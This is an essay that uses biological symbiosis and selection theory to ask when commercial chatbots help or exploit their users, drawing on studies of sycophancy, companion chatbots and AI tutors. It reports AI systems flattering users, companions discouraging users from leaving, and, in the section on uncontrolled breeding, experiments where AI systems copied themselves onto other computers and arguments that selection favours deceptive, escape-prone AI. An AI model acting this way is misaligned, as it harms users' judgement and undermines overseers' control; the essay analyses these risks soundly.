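# Selection pressures that push deployed AI from helping its users toward exploiting them

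## Background: partnerships in biology and how AI products change

Companies that run AI chatbots constantly release new versions, adjust old ones and withdraw others, based partly on how people respond. Biologists study a comparable situation, in which one organism lives on or in another and may help or harm it. Their concepts are useful for asking when an AI product will benefit its users and when it will gain at their expense.

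Suppose a company tests a chatbot update on a small share of its users. They rate the new version's answers higher than the old version's, and more of them come back the next day, because the new version agrees with them. It tells a woman who describes a quarrel with her sister that she was right, when most outsiders would have told her to apologise. The update is a success by the company's measures even though the chatbot now gives worse advice.

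Experiments on sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering a user beyond what the facts or the user's interests support, make the case plausible. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. They instructed the chatbot to treat the person's conduct as justified for some participants and as unjustified for the rest. People who talked with the sycophantic version rated its answers 9% higher in quality and their likelihood of using it again 13% higher. They also rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The design probably overstates the appeal of flattery, because the comparison chatbot was told to disapprove and some of the gap may reflect a dislike of criticism.

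In one experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 participants chatted briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, then picked the one they would most like to keep talking to. Just over half (54.6%) chose the sycophantic AI. These participants were more likely than the others to say that their choice understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice.

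*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared versions of a single model that differed only in their instructions. When a simulated user kept pressing the model to change its answers to factual questions, the version told to put accuracy first scored 81.9%, the version with no special instructions 59.6%, and the most flattering version 8.7%. Across two studies with about 400 people, the accurate version got the lowest ratings for respect and satisfaction, but extra flattery did not raise ratings above those of the version with no special instructions. People who used the chatbots to improve an email produced emails of similar quality whichever version they used. Whether an agreeable chatbot leaves someone worse off seems to depend a good deal on the task.

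### Symbiosis and its net effects

Anton de Bary defined symbiosis in the nineteenth century as "the living together of unlike organisms". Sørensen, Lowe and colleagues (2019) still use that definition in *The role of exploitation in the establishment of mutualistic microbial symbioses*. In biology the term includes parasitism, although in everyday speech it suggests harmony.

A symbiont is an organism that lives on or in another, its host. Biologists classify these relationships by how they affect each party's fitness, meaning its success at surviving and reproducing. A mutualism is a lasting relationship from which both parties gain on balance. In parasitism, one party gains and the other loses on balance. *Evolution of symbiosis with resource allocation from fecundity to survival* (Fukui, 2014) describes commensalism as a relationship that benefits the symbiont and leaves the host unaffected.

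Aphids and the bacterium *Buchnera aphidicola* are a standard example of mutualism. The bacteria live inside the aphids, and the two trade essential amino acids and other nutrients that each would struggle to get alone. *Ordospora pajunii*, which infects water fleas, is an example of a mild parasite. It is a microsporidium, one of a group of single-celled parasites related to fungi. *Phylogeny, morphology, virulence, ecology, and host range of Ordospora pajunii* reports that its virulence, the harm that a symbiont does to its host, is slight at most, and in some conditions infected fleas do better than uninfected ones.

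That kind of drift is common enough that biologists speak of a continuum from parasitism to mutualism, along which a pair of species can move. The clearest measurements in Sørensen and colleagues' review come from *Paramecium bursaria*, a single-celled pond organism that carries green algae inside it. The algae make sugar from light and pass much of it to the host, which supplies them with nitrogen. Because researchers can remove the algae and grow each partner separately, they can measure how much each gains or loses from the partnership. In the dark, a *Paramecium* without algae grows faster than one with them, so the algae are a burden. As the light gets stronger, the sugar comes to outweigh that burden without any change in either organism, and in bright light the host does far better with algae than without.

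At every light level, however, the algae grow more slowly inside the host than living free. By this measure the host exploits its symbiont, although the pair looks like a textbook mutualism. Biologists often miss such exploitation because they measure only one partner. According to *Experimental Evolution as an Underutilized Tool for Studying Beneficial Animal–Microbe Interactions*, many studies have shown that microbes benefit their hosts, but few have shown that hosts benefit their microbes.

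The virus M13 infects the bacterium *Escherichia coli* without killing it. Shapiro, Williams and Turner (2016), in *Evolution of parasitism and mutualism between filamentous phage M13 and Escherichia coli*, unexpectedly found that infected bacteria grew faster and more densely than uninfected ones in their laboratory plates. They then let the virus and bacteria evolve through 20 rounds of regrowth. In some cultures, the bacteria came to grow very fast when infected with the virus they had evolved with, but that virus no longer helped bacteria of the original strain. Whether a symbiont is a mutualist therefore depends on the host and the setting, and a symbiont that is good for one host may be bad for another.

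M13 also spreads by both of the routes that symbionts use. Vertical transmission, from a host to its offspring, happens when an infected bacterium divides and its daughter cells inherit the virus. Horizontal transmission happens when free virus particles enter an unrelated bacterium.

None of these classifications depends on what anyone intends. A virus intends nothing, and biologists class it by adding up what it costs its host and what it brings. The same rule carries over to AI. A company may sincerely want to help people and still run a product that leaves them worse off, and a company that cares only about revenue may run one that does them good. The sum does need a point of comparison, though. For *Paramecium* it is the same animal without algae, and for a chatbot's users it would be similar people without the chatbot. (Exploitation sets a stricter test, because it compares the user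 with an available alternative.)

### How a chatbot comes to behave as it does

A large language model is a program that takes a piece of text and computes which words are likely to come next. Its behaviour depends on billions of internal numbers called weights. Developers first pretrain the model by running it over an enormous collection of text and gradually adjusting the weights until it predicts that text well. The resulting base model has learned a lot about language and many facts, but it makes a poor assistant because it is as likely to continue a user's question as to answer it.

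OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company next trains the base model for ChatGPT. Developers first fine-tune it to imitate a broad set of ideal responses written by people or existing models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model responds to prompts and the training system scores the responses, adjusting the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The scores combine several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe and liked by users. Developers shape the model's behaviour by choosing how much each signal counts. OpenAI calls this choice difficult.

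OpenAI then tests a finished candidate on fixed sets of questions in mathematics, coding and chat, checks it for safety, and has experienced staff talk with it to see whether anything feels wrong. If it does well, the company runs an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users while everyone else keeps the old one, and compares the two groups. OpenAI may start with many candidates. For a GPT-4o update in April 2025, which the company withdrew within days because it flattered people, engineers built many versions with slightly different recipes (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*). They used scores for intelligence and safety to narrow these to a handful, and tested only those on users.

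After release, companies can still change a chatbot's manner without changing its weights, by rewriting the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation. Naveed and Fain produced all their versions this way, which gives an idea of how much a prompt can do. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record a series of such adjustments. In January 2026 the company used a new system prompt to make its default model more conversational. It made the tone more measured in February, cut back on caveats in March, and shortened answers that had grown too long in May.

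Eventually the company retires the model. Usage has some influence on this decision. When OpenAI announced the retirement of GPT-4o, it pointed out that only 0.1% of users still chose that model each day. But a company may also retire a popular model. In November 2026, OpenAI set a retirement date for GPT-5.6, and *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (Blake, 2026) reports complaints from fans who consider its replacement inferior.

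### Where usage, retention and revenue enter

Users' reactions affect several of these stages. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can serve as a reward signal in training, where they alter the weights directly. OpenAI also looks at those ratings in A/B tests, along with users' preferences between two side-by-side answers and their patterns of use. Retention, the share of users who stay over a period, matters in these tests and in company goals. Churn is the share who leave. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that by April 2025 the rate at which people came back daily or weekly had become an important measure for ChatGPT, and that an internal memo that October set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of December.

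In *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI defends return visits as a measure of success, arguing that people come back because the product is useful and that those it really helps will subscribe for the long term. It adds that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. This may be true of many users, but a return visit looks the same in the data whether the last conversation solved a problem or merely felt pleasant.

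A company may also change a product to raise revenue or cut costs. In August 2025 OpenAI introduced a router, software that sent each question either to a fast, cheap model or to a slower one that reasons at length before it answers. Four months later the company removed it for free users and for subscribers to its $5 plan. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, which draws on reporting by WIRED, cites a source who said that the waits, sometimes of several minutes, had reduced the number of daily users. Cost probably played a part as well, since the router had raised the share of free users who reached the reasoning models from under 1% to 7%, and those models cost more to run. OpenAI said that these users preferred the standard chat. The removal was not clearly a loss for them, since someone who wants a quick answer loses something by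 waiting three minutes for a better one.

Not every change to an AI product is meant to hold users' attention. In March 2026 OpenAI trained or instructed its default model to use fewer teaser phrases such as "You'll never believe…", which had presumably kept some people reading. Companies can also use retention to decide what to promote. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes*, the rankings of plugins, add-ons that link ChatGPT to other services, have since August 2026 favoured those that people keep using after they install them.

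### Matching the two vocabularies

The biological terms have rough counterparts in AI, and some of the pairs are a good deal rougher than others.

| Biology | AI | How well the pair fits |
|---|---|---|
| Host | User | Fairly well, though a user can compare products and complain |
| Symbiont | AI system | Loosely: one model serves millions of people at once, and a company controls it |
| Host fitness | The user's interests, such as health, money and sound judgement | Loosely: no single count, like offspring, sums them up |
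| Virulence | Harm to the user | Well as a definition, but harm is hard to measure |
| Horizontal transmission | Acquisition of new users | Fairly well |
| Vertical transmission | Keeping a user from one version to the next | Loosely: the user is the same person, not a descendant |
| Host death | Churn | Loosely: a user who leaves is alive and may return |

The symbiont's row omits a third party, the company that runs the AI. *Buchnera* benefits directly from its partnership, whereas a chatbot's subscription fees go to the company, which also decides whether the model continues. It is therefore an open question what gains or loses on the AI side (a persona, a model or a company), and whether anything there undergoes selection in the biologist's sense. The company can also move users to a new model without asking them. When OpenAI retired its GPT-5.1 models in March 2026, existing conversations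 continued on their successors.

The analogy needs the most care when applied to churn. A parasite that kills its host usually loses its home, so severe harm tends to hurt the parasite too. A user may leave a chatbot because it harmed her, but she may also leave because of the price, or because it helped her find a job and she no longer needs it. A harmed user may also stay, like the woman who came back the day after reading that she was right about her sister.

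## What is being selected: personas, models or companies

In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions under which any population evolves by natural selection. Its members must vary, new members must resemble the ones they come from, and some variants must spread faster than others. These conditions do not require genes or living things, so they can apply to chatbots.

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that AI meets all three conditions for natural selection. AI systems vary because many companies build them and customers adapt them to different jobs. Successors inherit traits because developers modify existing models or have new ones imitate old ones. Even when developers train a model from scratch, they usually reuse a design, dataset or training recipe that worked before, and inheritance requires only some resemblance. Variants spread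 at different rates because people use, copy and imitate some more than others. If all this is true, traits that help an AI system spread will become more common, whether or not anyone intended them. Being useful is one such trait, but Hendrycks points out that merely appearing useful also makes people more likely to adopt a product.

Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, also expects competition among companies and armed forces to favour AI agents that deceive people and seek power, and he thinks humans may eventually lose control of their future as a result. Much less is required for chatbots to become flattering. Flattery only has to bring users back, and the company has to build its next version from whatever brought them back.

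Hendrycks cites the Price equation as the general mathematical form of this logic. It splits the change in a trait's average into two parts:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w Δz) / w̄

In this equation, z is the trait, w is the number of successors a variant leaves, Δz is the difference in the trait between a variant and its successors, and a bar marks an average. The covariance term measures selection. The other term measures how the trait changes as it passes from one version to the next.

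Suppose a company has two chatbots, one that flatters in 20% of its answers and one that flatters in 40%. Users prefer the second, so the company builds three successors from it and only one from the first. If the successors flatter as often as their predecessors, average flattery rises from 30% to 35%, entirely through selection. But if engineers also cut flattery by five percentage points in every successor, the average stays at 30%. Much of the dispute about AI evolution is over which effect is larger, selection or the changes made to each successor.

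### Three things that can spread

The forum post *Darwin's LLMs* uses the biologist Richard Dawkins's broad definition of a replicator, "any entity in the universe of which copies are made". A persona, meaning a stable character that a language model displays in conversation, may be little more than a page of instructions that anyone can copy. A lineage is a line of AI models that share weights, data or a training recipe and pass traits to successors. Products and the firms that sell them also grow, shrink and imitate one another.

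| What spreads | Copying | What the successor inherits | Generation time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona or pattern of text | Someone pastes, posts or imitates the text | The wording, though another model may act it out differently | Minutes to weeks |
| Model lineage | A developer builds a new model from an older one | Weights, training data or recipe | Weeks to a year or so |
| Product or firm | A rival imitates it, or it grows | Code, staff, working habits, customers | Months to years |

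Personas change fastest, and companies have the least control over them. OpenAI can change a persona every month by rewriting its system prompt. Users can also move a favourite character from one company's chatbot to another's, and some personas spread because they get their users to post them elsewhere.

A company that runs the same weights on ten thousand servers has made ten thousand copies of a model, but the copies are identical, so there is no variation for selection to act on. The relevant generation is the next version of the model. Lo and Zhao's mathematical model of when helping people is advantageous also follows lineages.

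These lineages are not separate. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich observe that technology companies constantly borrow from one another, much as bacteria swap genes, and that AI developers who publish their work make borrowing easier still. They argue that this mixing weakens natural selection. They are right about competition between lineages, which matters less once every lineage has the same feature, but borrowing may spread the feature itself faster. Hendrycks mentions that TikTok's competitors copied its addictive short clips. The clips spread without any rival having to go out of business.

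Firms are awkward to treat as units of selection because they do not have offspring. *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* uses simulations to argue that a population can evolve by natural selection even if its members only persist or disappear. *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* takes the stricter view that only things that reproduce on their own are units of selection. The disagreement matters for biological theory, but on either view a company that goes bankrupt stops making chatbots. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) takes the first view and models selection as acting at once on single agents, teams, divisions and whole corporations.

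A trait can do well at one of these levels and badly at another. Hendrycks describes how Microsoft once made its browser, Internet Explorer, necessary for certain websites and prevented users from removing it. This protected the browser for a while, but it became slow and unreliable, people left, and Microsoft issued the final version in 2022. Microsoft itself did fine, and now offers a browser called Edge, built on the same technology as Google's Chrome.

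The flattering GPT-4o update is a similar case in AI, since it beat the other candidate versions in OpenAI's tests and then failed after its public release. Similarly, if a developer publishes its model's weights, the model and its descendants may spread to thousands of servers while other companies collect the fees. The claim that the market rewards helpful AI could therefore be true of companies over several years but false of the candidate versions they test in a given month.

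### The case for domestication

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI meets Lewontin's conditions. They deny that anything about selfishness follows, because dogs meet the conditions too. Dogs vary, puppies resemble their parents, and some dogs leave more offspring than others. Yet most breeds are friendly, because people kill aggressive dogs or keep them from breeding. Biologists call an animal domesticated when humans control its reproduction. (House cats, most of which choose their own mates, only partly qualify.)

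By that standard, today's AI is thoroughly domesticated. People decide which models to develop, release and withdraw, and GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by outcompeting other models in the wild. Boudry (2025) notes in *The Selfish Machine* that when a chatbot encourages suicide or urges a journalist to leave his spouse, its makers rush to stamp out the behaviour. On this view, Hendrycks's argument uses "natural selection" in two senses. Lewontin's definition includes deliberate breeding, but the cuckoos and liver flukes that Hendrycks uses to show how selfish evolved creatures can be are products of blind selection, in which nobody chooses.

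Fierce competition need not change this. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer because passengers care about safety, regulators insist on it, and an airline with a bad record may go out of business. Boudry and Friederich give nuclear power as another example.

They also argue that engineers need not wait for a good variant to appear. An aircraft designer who knows some aerodynamics can predict which changes will help and can replace a whole design at once. AI developers understand their systems less well, but they can also notice a fault and train it out. For example, a company could remove flattery from every successor before any user left because of it. In the Price equation, such changes make the transmission term large.

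This argument gives strong reason to doubt that we will breed power-hungry machines by accident. It is much less reassuring for users because, as Boudry and Friederich themselves quote from Darwin, "Man selects only for his own good". A docile cow is good for the farmer who breeds it. With a chatbot, the company is the breeder, and the user, whose interests only sometimes match the company's, is more like the person who has to live with the animal.

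Boudry concedes much of this in a later essay, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* He writes that companies that select AI for engagement may well do social harm, just as tobacco companies did when they designed cigarettes to be addictive. He attributes such harm to people seeking profit and not to blind evolution, which is fair, but the distinction makes little difference to the people harmed. Selection also continues when humans do the choosing. *The causes of COVID-19* quotes the philosopher Robert Brandon's remark that artificial selection is "just one type of natural selection". A firm that keeps whatever raises revenue is an environment in which traits that raise revenue spread, including some that nobody at the firm has noticed.

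Breeders can also select only for what they observe. As Darwin wrote, "Man can act only on external and visible characters". *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) gives this as its main reason for thinking that breeding AI can go wrong. Developers judge a complex system by its outward behaviour, so their tests may miss rare, catastrophic failures. Boudry and Friederich argue that the problem is old, though, since potato breeders who knew nothing about genes sometimes produced poisonous varieties.

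The same limit applies to direct design. An engineer who optimises for return visits will probably get them sooner than blind variation would, along with whatever else produces them. The two methods also overlap a good deal in practice. OpenAI, for example, chose the GPT-4o update from many candidates by trial and error, without being able to fully predict the results.

Boudry's best answer is that users, like breeders, also select which AI systems succeed. Companies have reason to make AI safe and accurate if customers want it, and airlines show that this can work. But plane crashes are widely reported, while someone whose chatbot has slightly worsened her judgement of her sister may never find out, and may well give it a high rating.

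### When nobody controls the breeding

How long humans will keep doing the selecting is also disputed. In *Evolvable AI* (2026), the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment without human control.

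One of their examples of an ecosystem is Tierra, a simulated world in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Over many generations, such systems have produced parasites, and then parasites of those parasites. The Darwin Gödel Machine is harder to classify. It picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a modified version, and tests the result. Müller and colleagues consider it a step towards an ecosystem. Boudry replies that this is still breeding, because the agents succeed or fail on coding tests that humans chose, and he seems to be right about this example.

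Breeders might lose control simply because there are too many of them. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, hobbyists, competitors and platforms can alter and copy it. The developer may have selected for docility, but a platform may then select for engagement or for posts that go viral. Boudry compares this to medieval farming, where thousands of people bred crops without any central plan, and suggests that such varied preferences make it less likely that all AI will evolve in one direction. But if most platforms earn money from attention, their preferences may not vary much, and they may select for the same traits.

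Müller and his co-authors worry more about intelligence. Farmers bred cows for milk and maize for bigger cobs, and neither trait made the organism harder to control. AI developers select for cognitive ability, which might have that effect. Boudry's counterexample is chess programs, which became far better than any grandmaster without becoming harder to switch off. This shows that greater intelligence doesn't necessarily make a system harder to control. But a chess program can only play chess, whereas an agent with access to other computers can use its abilities in more ways.

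According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, any imperfect attempt to control the reproduction of evolving AI will select most strongly for traits that help it escape, much as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Boudry agrees that self-copying AI would be hard to eradicate and thinks some will probably escape eventually, but he expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has gone on for decades without catastrophe.

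Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, and others in which they copied themselves to computers by exploiting weaknesses in them. They add that evolution did not produce these abilities, but the experiments do show that copying, at least, no longer always requires a human decision. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, complain that regulators have no agreed measurement for telling when a system has crossed from one scenario to the other. A system may also cross at one level and not another. For example, companies still firmly control which of their models they release, while a persona that users pass around already spreads without anyone in charge.

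The biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg suggest that humans and AI could come to function as a single "evolutionary individual", as two microbes did when they merged into the first complex cell (Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, *Between Cooperation and Convergence*, 2025). In this scenario, AI does not escape. People train it, it influences how they think and behave, and they gradually come to depend on it. Selection could then act on the combination rather than on either part alone.

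For that to happen, the combination would have to pass from parents to children. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (Rainey, 2023) proposes that parents' devices could transfer their algorithms to their children's devices. Families whose AI helped them to thrive would then pass it on together with their genes, so the human-AI pair would meet Lewontin's conditions. Present chatbots are not inherited this way. Millions of unrelated people share a model, and a company replaces it every few months. These chatbots are closer to a possibility described in *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2025), a centralised AI that shapes people but does not reproduce with them. Such an AI could change its users a great deal without its survival depending on whether their families did well.

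## What counts as exploiting a user

An AI system exploits a user when the system or its provider gains from behaviour that leaves the user worse off than an available alternative would. Profit alone isn't exploitation, because a company can also profit when its AI changes users for the better. A chatbot that flatters a subscriber exploits her if the flattery keeps her subscribing and a franker chatbot, which the company could have offered, would have served her better.

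Biologists faced a similar problem with the word "cheating", which they had long applied to partners in a mutualism without agreeing on what it meant. In 2015, Emily Jones, Maren Friesen and 12 colleagues reviewed dozens of studies of supposed cheating. According to Michigan State University, most of these studies had tested only whether one partner gave too little or took too much, not whether the other suffered. The reviewers proposed calling a behaviour cheating only if it raises the cheat's fitness above the average for its own population and lowers its partner's fitness below the average for the partner's population. They found very little evidence of cheating by that standard, though Friesen says it may still be common.

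Both definitions require one side to gain and the other to lose, but they use different benchmarks. If every chatbot flattered its users equally, none would do better than average by flattering, so none would be cheating in Jones and Friesen's sense. All of them could still be exploiting their users if some company could have offered a franker chatbot. The difference matters for AI because companies readily copy one another's features.

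Other writers use "exploitation" more broadly. In *The exploitation of mutualisms* (2001), exploiters are organisms that take the benefits a mutualist offers and give nothing back, whether or not this harms the mutualist much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* defines it as taking unfair advantage of others and gives sweatshops as an alleged example. A sweatshop worker may well be better off than she would be with no job, but critics still object because her employer could treat her better. Similarly, a user may benefit from a chatbot overall even though one of its habits exploits her.

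### Errors, prices and paternalism

If a chatbot gives someone the wrong train time and she waits an hour on the platform, that is an ordinary error, because nobody gains from it. Other errors come with a trait that benefits the company. *Training AI chatbots to be warm and empathetic* (Dolan, 2026) reports that models trained to be friendly gave worse medical advice and agreed more often with false beliefs, especially when a user expressed vulnerability. If the friendliness brings people back, the company gains from the same behaviour that produces the mistakes. This can be exploitation even if everyone at the company regrets the mistakes.

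A user who pays $20 a month would always be better off paying $10, so a literal reading of the definition would count almost every profit as exploitation. The test should therefore be whether the AI could have served her better for about the same money. If it could not, and the service is worth more than $20 to her, she has paid a fair price. A company may also overcharge people who cannot easily leave, but that has more to do with market power than with how the AI behaves.

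The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* defines paternalism as interfering with a person against their will, on the grounds that it will make them better off or protect them from harm. A chatbot that refuses to write a student's essay because she needs the practice is paternalistic, but one that writes every essay she asks for may exploit her even though it respects her wishes. Judging that a contented user is being exploited is not paternalistic, because the judgement alone doesn't interfere with anyone. A company can also act on that judgement without overriding the user, for instance by telling the student that she will miss out on practice and letting her choose.

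### Hard cases

A lonely man may value talking to an AI companion every evening, yet see his friends less than he used to. Whether he is worse off depends on how he would otherwise spend his evenings. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial in which 296 first-semester university students spent two weeks texting a randomly chosen fellow student, chatting with a supportive chatbot, or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Students were in a better mood after using the chatbot than after journaling, but the chatbot did not reduce their loneliness any more than journaling did. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, by about 9% according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*.

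So the chatbot helped the students as much as a diary did, but less than a stranger did. These students had plenty of strangers around them, and the researchers accept that a companion chatbot might help more isolated people, such as the elderly. There is some evidence that companion chatbots can reduce loneliness, including a study reported in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026).

The evidence that AI companions displace friends is suggestive at best. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a platform for chatting with invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. At the follow-up, people who used the chatbots more intensively spent less time with others in person, and those who spent less time with others reported lower well-being. But the links were weak, and the study measured time with others only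 at the follow-up, so chatbots may have displaced friends, or people whose friends had drifted away may have turned to chatbots. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, which followed more than 2,000 adults for a year, found links in both directions: feeling less connected predicted more chatbot use later, and more use predicted more emotional isolation, though not a decline on a broader measure of social connection.

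If an AI companion takes up evenings that a man would have spent with friends, and the company earns more as a result, the companion exploits him even though he values it. It probably doesn't exploit him if those evenings would otherwise have been empty. The company has some control over which happens. It could build a companion that encourages him to ring a friend, but some existing apps try to talk users out of ending a conversation.

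A tutor that raises grades but weakens skill is an easier case, because researchers have built an alternative. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that tested two GPT-4 mathematics tutors on nearly a thousand high-school students. One tutor worked like ordinary ChatGPT, and the other had instructions designed to protect learning. The ordinary tutor raised grades on practice problems by 48% and the protective one by 127%. When the researchers took the tutors away, students who had used the ordinary one scored 17% lower than students who had never had a tutor. The safeguards largely removed this loss. According to Knowledge at Wharton, students who used AI were also too optimistic about their learning, so they might well have given the harmful tutor a good review.

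This shows that a better tutor was available, which meets the second condition for exploitation. The first condition would be met only if a company won more business by handing out answers than by using the safeguards.

Whether an AI is exploiting a user also depends on what the user wants. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave adults a set of fraction problems, some with help from GPT-5, and then removed the AI without warning. In their second experiment, people who had used AI solved 71% of the remaining problems, compared with 77% for those who had worked alone. Those who had mostly asked the AI for answers solved 65%, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%, though the two groups may have differed in other ways because people chose how to use the AI. A drop like this matters to a student with an exam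 next month, but not to an adult who just wants a fraction worked out. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026) adds that some of the drop in such experiments may come from lost motivation or from having to adjust suddenly, and that there is little evidence yet on how long it lasts.

A user may know that a chatbot flatters her and prefer it that way, as many people seem to. If she writes poems for fun and wants to hear that they are lovely, a franker chatbot would not serve her better. But to choose flattery knowingly, she has to know how it affects her. She may realise that her chatbot is being kind but not that it has made her less willing to apologise to her sister, as flattery did to participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiment. If she would choose differently once she knew, her present preference does not settle whether the chatbot is exploiting her. Her sister may be harmed too,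 but the definition counts only harm to the user.

The last case is a product that harms 2% of its users and benefits the rest. Suppose that out of 100 users, 98 gain one unit of well-being each and two lose 20 units each. The total gain is 58 units, so the product is mutualistic on average. It may still exploit the two, depending on whether the company gains from the behaviour that hurts them, perhaps because they are its heaviest users, and whether it could spare them without much loss to everyone else. Sometimes it could, because a chatbot can treat users differently, although training on users' reactions can also teach a model to single out vulnerable people for worse treatment. If the company has no way to spare them, the harm is more like a drug's rare side effect than exploitation, though it may still be a good reason to withdraw the product.

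### Liking, wanting and coming back

The man with the companion and the student with the answer-giving tutor both keep coming back. This doesn't prove that the products are good for them, though a company could easily think it does. Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to seek it out again. The two usually go together, but a smoker may crave cigarettes as much as ever while enjoying them less. A return visit is a sign of wanting but weaker evidence of liking, and people can like a product that doesn't benefit them.

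Return visits are still some evidence that a product helps its users. After the UBC trial ended, the students who had texted a peer were the most likely to continue, and they were the group whose loneliness had eased. But the chatbot's users were also more likely to continue than the journal writers, even though the chatbot had eased loneliness no more than the journal had.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether liking and wanting diverge when people talk regularly to a chatbot that acts like a friend. The researchers used Llama-3.1-70B, a model with published weights, which represents text internally as long lists of numbers. They trained a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers that makes the model more relationship-seeking when added to these internal lists and more distant when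 subtracted. A relationship-seeking model jokes, expresses emotion, claims to have lived through things and confides in the user. The researchers could set the vector's strength precisely, and users could not talk the model out of the behavior as easily as they could if it came from a written instruction. The study used five strengths, from −1 (coldest) through 0 (the unaltered model) to +1 (warmest).

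They then ran two randomised trials with 3,534 British adults in all. In one, 2,028 people signed up to talk to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the other, 1,506 people had a single session and answered more questions about a month later. Both trials randomised the strength of the model's relationship-seeking, whether people discussed personal matters or government policy, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations.

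In the first session of the four-week trial, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session this lead had shrunk to 4 points, because ratings of the relationship-seeking versions had fallen and ratings of the relationship-avoiding ones had gradually risen. Helpfulness ratings hardly differed between the two at any stage.

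However, participants grew more attached. Each week they rated how sad they felt that their conversations were over, which the researchers call separation distress. This rating averaged 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions. It also rose over the month in every group, and faster with the warmer versions, although most of the rise came in the final week, when people were about to lose access. Meanwhile, participants came to feel less understood by the AI. People who had talked to the relationship-seeking versions also reported about 6 points more interest in future AI companionship.

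The researchers found no lasting benefit to offset this. People's mood was slightly better after talking to a relationship-seeking version of the AI, but after four weeks these versions had no discernible effect on emotional health, loneliness or social connection. People who had discussed personal matters ended the month in marginally worse emotional health than those who had debated policy. Kirk and colleagues suspect the personal conversations were a missed opportunity more than a direct harm, because people who had them did about as well as people who had used the AI only once, while those who debated policy did better.

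Engagement and attachment both peaked at a warmth strength of +0.5, and people liked the warmest version less. The researchers also scored 100 commercial and open models and estimated that the median model released in 2025 was at about +0.28. A company that followed its users' ratings would therefore have had reason to make a typical chatbot somewhat warmer, but not as warm as possible.

About 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. The relationship-seeking versions produced one more case of this pattern for every 23 people than the relationship-avoiding versions did. The researchers sorted people by whether each measure went up or down, so even a small change counted, and the extra cases were not necessarily addictions. Liking and wanting both rose in 45% of participants.

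The trials have other limits. The researchers did not randomly assign people to one trial or the other, so differences between a month's use and a single session may have other causes. They paid people to come back, so they could not observe whether wanting leads to return visits. They measured separation distress with a single question, and being sad when something ends is not obviously a bad sign. The participants were British adults who chatted briefly with one fairly old model, and someone who spends hours a day with a commercial companion might react quite differently. Habit is also not unique to companions. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day trial with 183 people in which word games were more habit-forming than an AI companion.

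The warm versions did not measurably harm people compared with the cold ones, so the trials do not show exploitation. They do give good reason to distrust first impressions, and companies usually train models on ratings of single conversations, where a warm chatbot has its largest advantage.

### Measuring whether users benefit

To judge whether a product is a mutualist, a company should compare how its users fare with how similar people fare without it. But to learn whether the product exploits its users, the company has to compare them with people who use a better-behaved version, as Bastani and colleagues did. A/B tests could supply that second comparison if companies looked beyond ratings and usage. Kirk and Summerfield, in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, argue that AI should balance immediate well-being with long-term autonomy and human relationships, and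 companies could measure those too.

The measurement must also run long enough for harm to appear. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) uses 30 months of records on 26,811 Chinese secondary-school students, most of whom took up AI during that time. Six months after they started, their homework scores were 18% higher and their monthly exam scores were 20% lower. Their scores on high school and college entrance exams eventually fell by 24% and 18%, respectively, but the full loss took about two years to appear. Because students chose whether to use AI, these estimates assume that users would otherwise have progressed like non-users, and the size of the losses casts some doubt on that assumption. Still, the drop in monthly exam scores was small in the first month, so a company running a four-week test would have seen homework scores improve and missed most of the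 harm.

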